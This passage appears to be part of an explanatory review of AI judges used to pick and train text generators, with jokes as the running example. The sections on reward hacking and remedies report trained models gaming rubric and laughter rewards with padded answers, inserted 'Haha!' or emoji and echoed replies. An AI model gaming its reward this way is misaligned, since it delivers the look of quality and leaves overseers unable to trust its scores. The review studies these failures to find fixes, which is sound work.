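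Ties made selection harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. That set included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. The benefit was less consistent when the judge had to choose from four answers.

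*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI research agents, also found that accuracy dropped when a judge had to find the one verified result among several flawed ones instead of comparing two results. Some of this drop is expected, because random guessing is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

### Whether better verdicts produce better outputs

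*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate judges also train better models. The judges applied question-specific rubrics to answers about medicine and science, and the researchers trained two small models on the verdicts. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models' answers. The table shows the effect of three changes to how the judges worked.

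| Change | Judge's accuracy | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with a small judge, lower in all 4 with a larger one | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Explanation after the verdict, compared with explanation first or none | Highest in 5 of 8 settings | Best or joint best in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one prompt instead of separate prompts | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

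The second and third changes usually affected accuracy and training results in the same direction, but the first did not. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts, yet they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings seem to have made up for their lower accuracy by producing fewer ties. This is the likely reason because the training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question and learn from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. Many of the differences between trained models were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the counts show a tendency rather than a large effect.

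Zhang and colleagues also tried selection without training. Answers picked by a judge scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. This 2.2-fold increase is close to the 2.1 that the bell-curve formula predicts, so there was no sign that rare texts spoiled the selection. But the final grader also scored answers against question-specific rubrics, so it could have missed any fault that the rubrics left out. The study has no human ratings and includes no jokes, for which nobody can write such a precise rubric.

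Judges were less reliable when they had to pick promising answers before the model had finished writing them. For one of the two models, picking early gave worse science answers than no selection. It would probably work even less well for jokes, because a reader can't tell whether a joke works until the punchline.

### HumorGen's training comparison

*HumorGen* offers more direct evidence about jokes. Two models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas such as a cynic and an absurdist, and the Llama judge ranked each set. Ajayi and Mitra first trained a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model to imitate the top ten jokes for each prompt. They kept ten instead of one so that the model would learn several styles of humour.

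They then tried two kinds of further training on the same rankings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to write the higher-ranked joke in a pair. Each pair had one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five. The other method, O-GRPO, uses all 24 jokes and weights each by how far its rating is above or below the group's average.

Neither DPO nor O-GRPO improved on imitation. On 400 new prompts, the Llama judge rated the imitation model at 1128 and the DPO model at 1124. The Qwen judge rated them at 1132 and 1138, and the intervals overlapped under both judges. O-GRPO did worse, at 1071 under the Llama judge. Ajayi and Mitra explain that a few excellent jokes raised the group average, so most jokes fell below it and the training mainly discouraged weak jokes instead of reinforcing good ones.

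They conclude that preference training adds little when the examples are already good. Another explanation is that the judge's rankings, which all three methods used, were not accurate enough to improve the outputs much further. A judge that can tell good jokes from bad ones may still be unable to tell which of two good jokes is better.

The human check is consistent with this. Three people compared 60 pairs of good jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them. The judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs and individual votes 52.4% of the time. If every pair had a winner, coin tosses would match the consensus on 50% of pairs, which is within the 95% interval around the judge's 58.3% (about 46% to 70%). Ajayi and Mitra describe 58.3% as well above chance, which would be more plausible if ties were common, because chance agreement would then be lower. Each of the 12 kinds of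 comparison had only five pairs, too few to confirm the ranking of particular models.

Ajayi and Mitra also trained the imitation model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They suggest that jokes written for performance work less well on the page. However, the ratings came from an automated judge, and judges in other studies favoured machine-written style, so ratings from human readers might have fallen less.

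### Satisfying the rubric without the quality

Training can exploit a rubric more thoroughly than selection can, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever earns a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model trained on the library checklist might learn to put a named person and a city in every joke and end on a word with two meanings. The polished pun about Gary in Leeds already gets five yes answers out of seven that way.

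Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions and found two causes of reward hacking. The first is that the judge applies the rubric badly, typically by accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly marked as satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

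The second cause is a gap in the rubric. Even when the stronger judge was used for training, models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. Listing what a joke should include is likewise much easier than listing every way it can fail.

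*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up scores across criteria. If each criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for missing the most important one by satisfying several easy ones. Training on summed medical criteria raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

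The same method had the opposite result in creative writing, where the equivalent score rose by 16.0 points. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in almost every comparison. The paper doesn't establish why, but suggests that the writing models may have worked extra material into the text instead of tacking it on. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) also reports success using a judge's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. The trained model's outputs were rated excellent 92% to 97% of the time on three measures. So rubric-based training doesn't always make writing worse. But human readers might be less impressed by the improvement, because the first study's scores all came from models, and the short-story judge tested by Tutone and colleagues seemed to reward detail more than people did.

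*Comedic Fool's Gold* tested a humour reward that doesn't use a rubric. A language model plays the other person in a conversation, and the reward depends on the probability that its next message begins with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically made laughter nearly 600 times as likely. Laughter in the other person's earlier messages also raised the score. Removing laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring blocked most of these tricks, but "xD" and three emoji still worked. A separate test of surprise accepted 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled and 12 of 50 witty ones, so the project rejected that test.

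The researcher tried these tricks deliberately, and the trained model did not learn to use them, but training did little for humour. In the final run, the humour score rose by only 0.009, short of the target of 0.015 set beforehand, although humour had the largest weight in the training reward. The combined score for humour, relevance and avoiding repetition rose from 0.65 to 0.74, almost entirely because of the other two components.

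### Remedies during training

**Changing how the criteria combine** helps somewhat. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same medical criteria and counting a group only if the answer met every item in it raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. Adding conditions that void a whole group raised it to 36.8. Having the judge read the full list and give one score did about as well, at 36.7. All three scores were still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Limiting answer length hardly helped. On the library checklist, a developer could credit a specific person or place only if the idea is also fresh, which would remove the reward for adding Gary to a stale pun.

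Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores on some dimensions can fall while the total rises. To address this, they compare a model's responses separately on each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria doesn't dominate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria during training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them.

**A separate judge for evaluation** can reveal problems that the training judge misses. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of a small Qwen judge. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other person had said and offer several alternative replies in brackets. A reward based on length stopped some of this but led to other tricks. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used for training. Mahmoud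 and colleagues found that a separate judge using the same rubric still misses whatever the rubric leaves out. At least one evaluation should therefore ask for an overall verdict without the rubric.

**Revising the rubric** can close gaps as they appear. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, compared machine-written stories with human ones and added three penalties for the faults it found, including predictable plots and clichés. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a model compare an expert grader's judgments of creative writing with those of a cheaper grader, then rewrite the rubric so that the cheaper grader ranks texts more like the expert. The goal is agreement on which responses are better than others, which is also what matters for selection. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, also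 train text generation with rubrics aligned with human experts. A developer who revises the training rubric should keep a fixed rubric for evaluation, or scores from different stages won't be comparable.

**Fresh human ratings** are the most direct check, and collecting them during training can show when to stop. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker judge, its scores kept rising, but results on an outside medical test peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain. A developer training a joke writer could have library users compare new jokes from the current and original models every 50 steps, and stop training when the current model's win rate stops rising. Each comparison needs a fair number of votes, because if readers prefer the current model's joke in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval still runs from about 50% to 69%.

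### Loss of variety

A judge that rates one joke at a time can't detect when a model repeats itself. If the pun on "fine" gets the highest score, a model trained only for reward maximizes its reward by repeating that pun every time. *Comedic Fool's Gold* cites a 2023 study in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25 jokes, though the study doesn't show how much of the repetition came from training on preferences.

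*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measures quality, diversity and novelty separately. Quality is the average usefulness of a response. Diversity is the average difference between two responses to the same prompt, and novelty is how much a response differs from the most similar one in a set of ordinary responses from the original model.

A developer can calculate a simple measure of diversity by hand, as the share of pairs of outputs that use different ideas. Suppose a model writes ten jokes about the library, two for each of five ideas. Ten jokes form 45 pairs, and 40 of those pairs have different ideas, so diversity is 40/45, or 0.89. After training, eight of the ten jokes use the pun on "fine" and the other two each use a different idea. Only 17 pairs now differ, so diversity has fallen to 0.38, even though the judge's average score could have risen.

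To restore variety, Chen and colleagues search for a set of instructions that make a model respond in different ways, discard those that lower quality too much, and pick one at random for each response. On a scale from 1 to 5, average diversity rose by 1.5 points (to 3.43) and novelty by 2.3 (to 3.34), while quality fell by 0.4 (to 3.30). The increase in novelty is partly to be expected, because the comparison set came from the original model. A language model gave all three scores. The loss of quality could be worthwhile for a chatbot that jokes with the same person every morning, but might not be for a newspaper that prints one joke a day.
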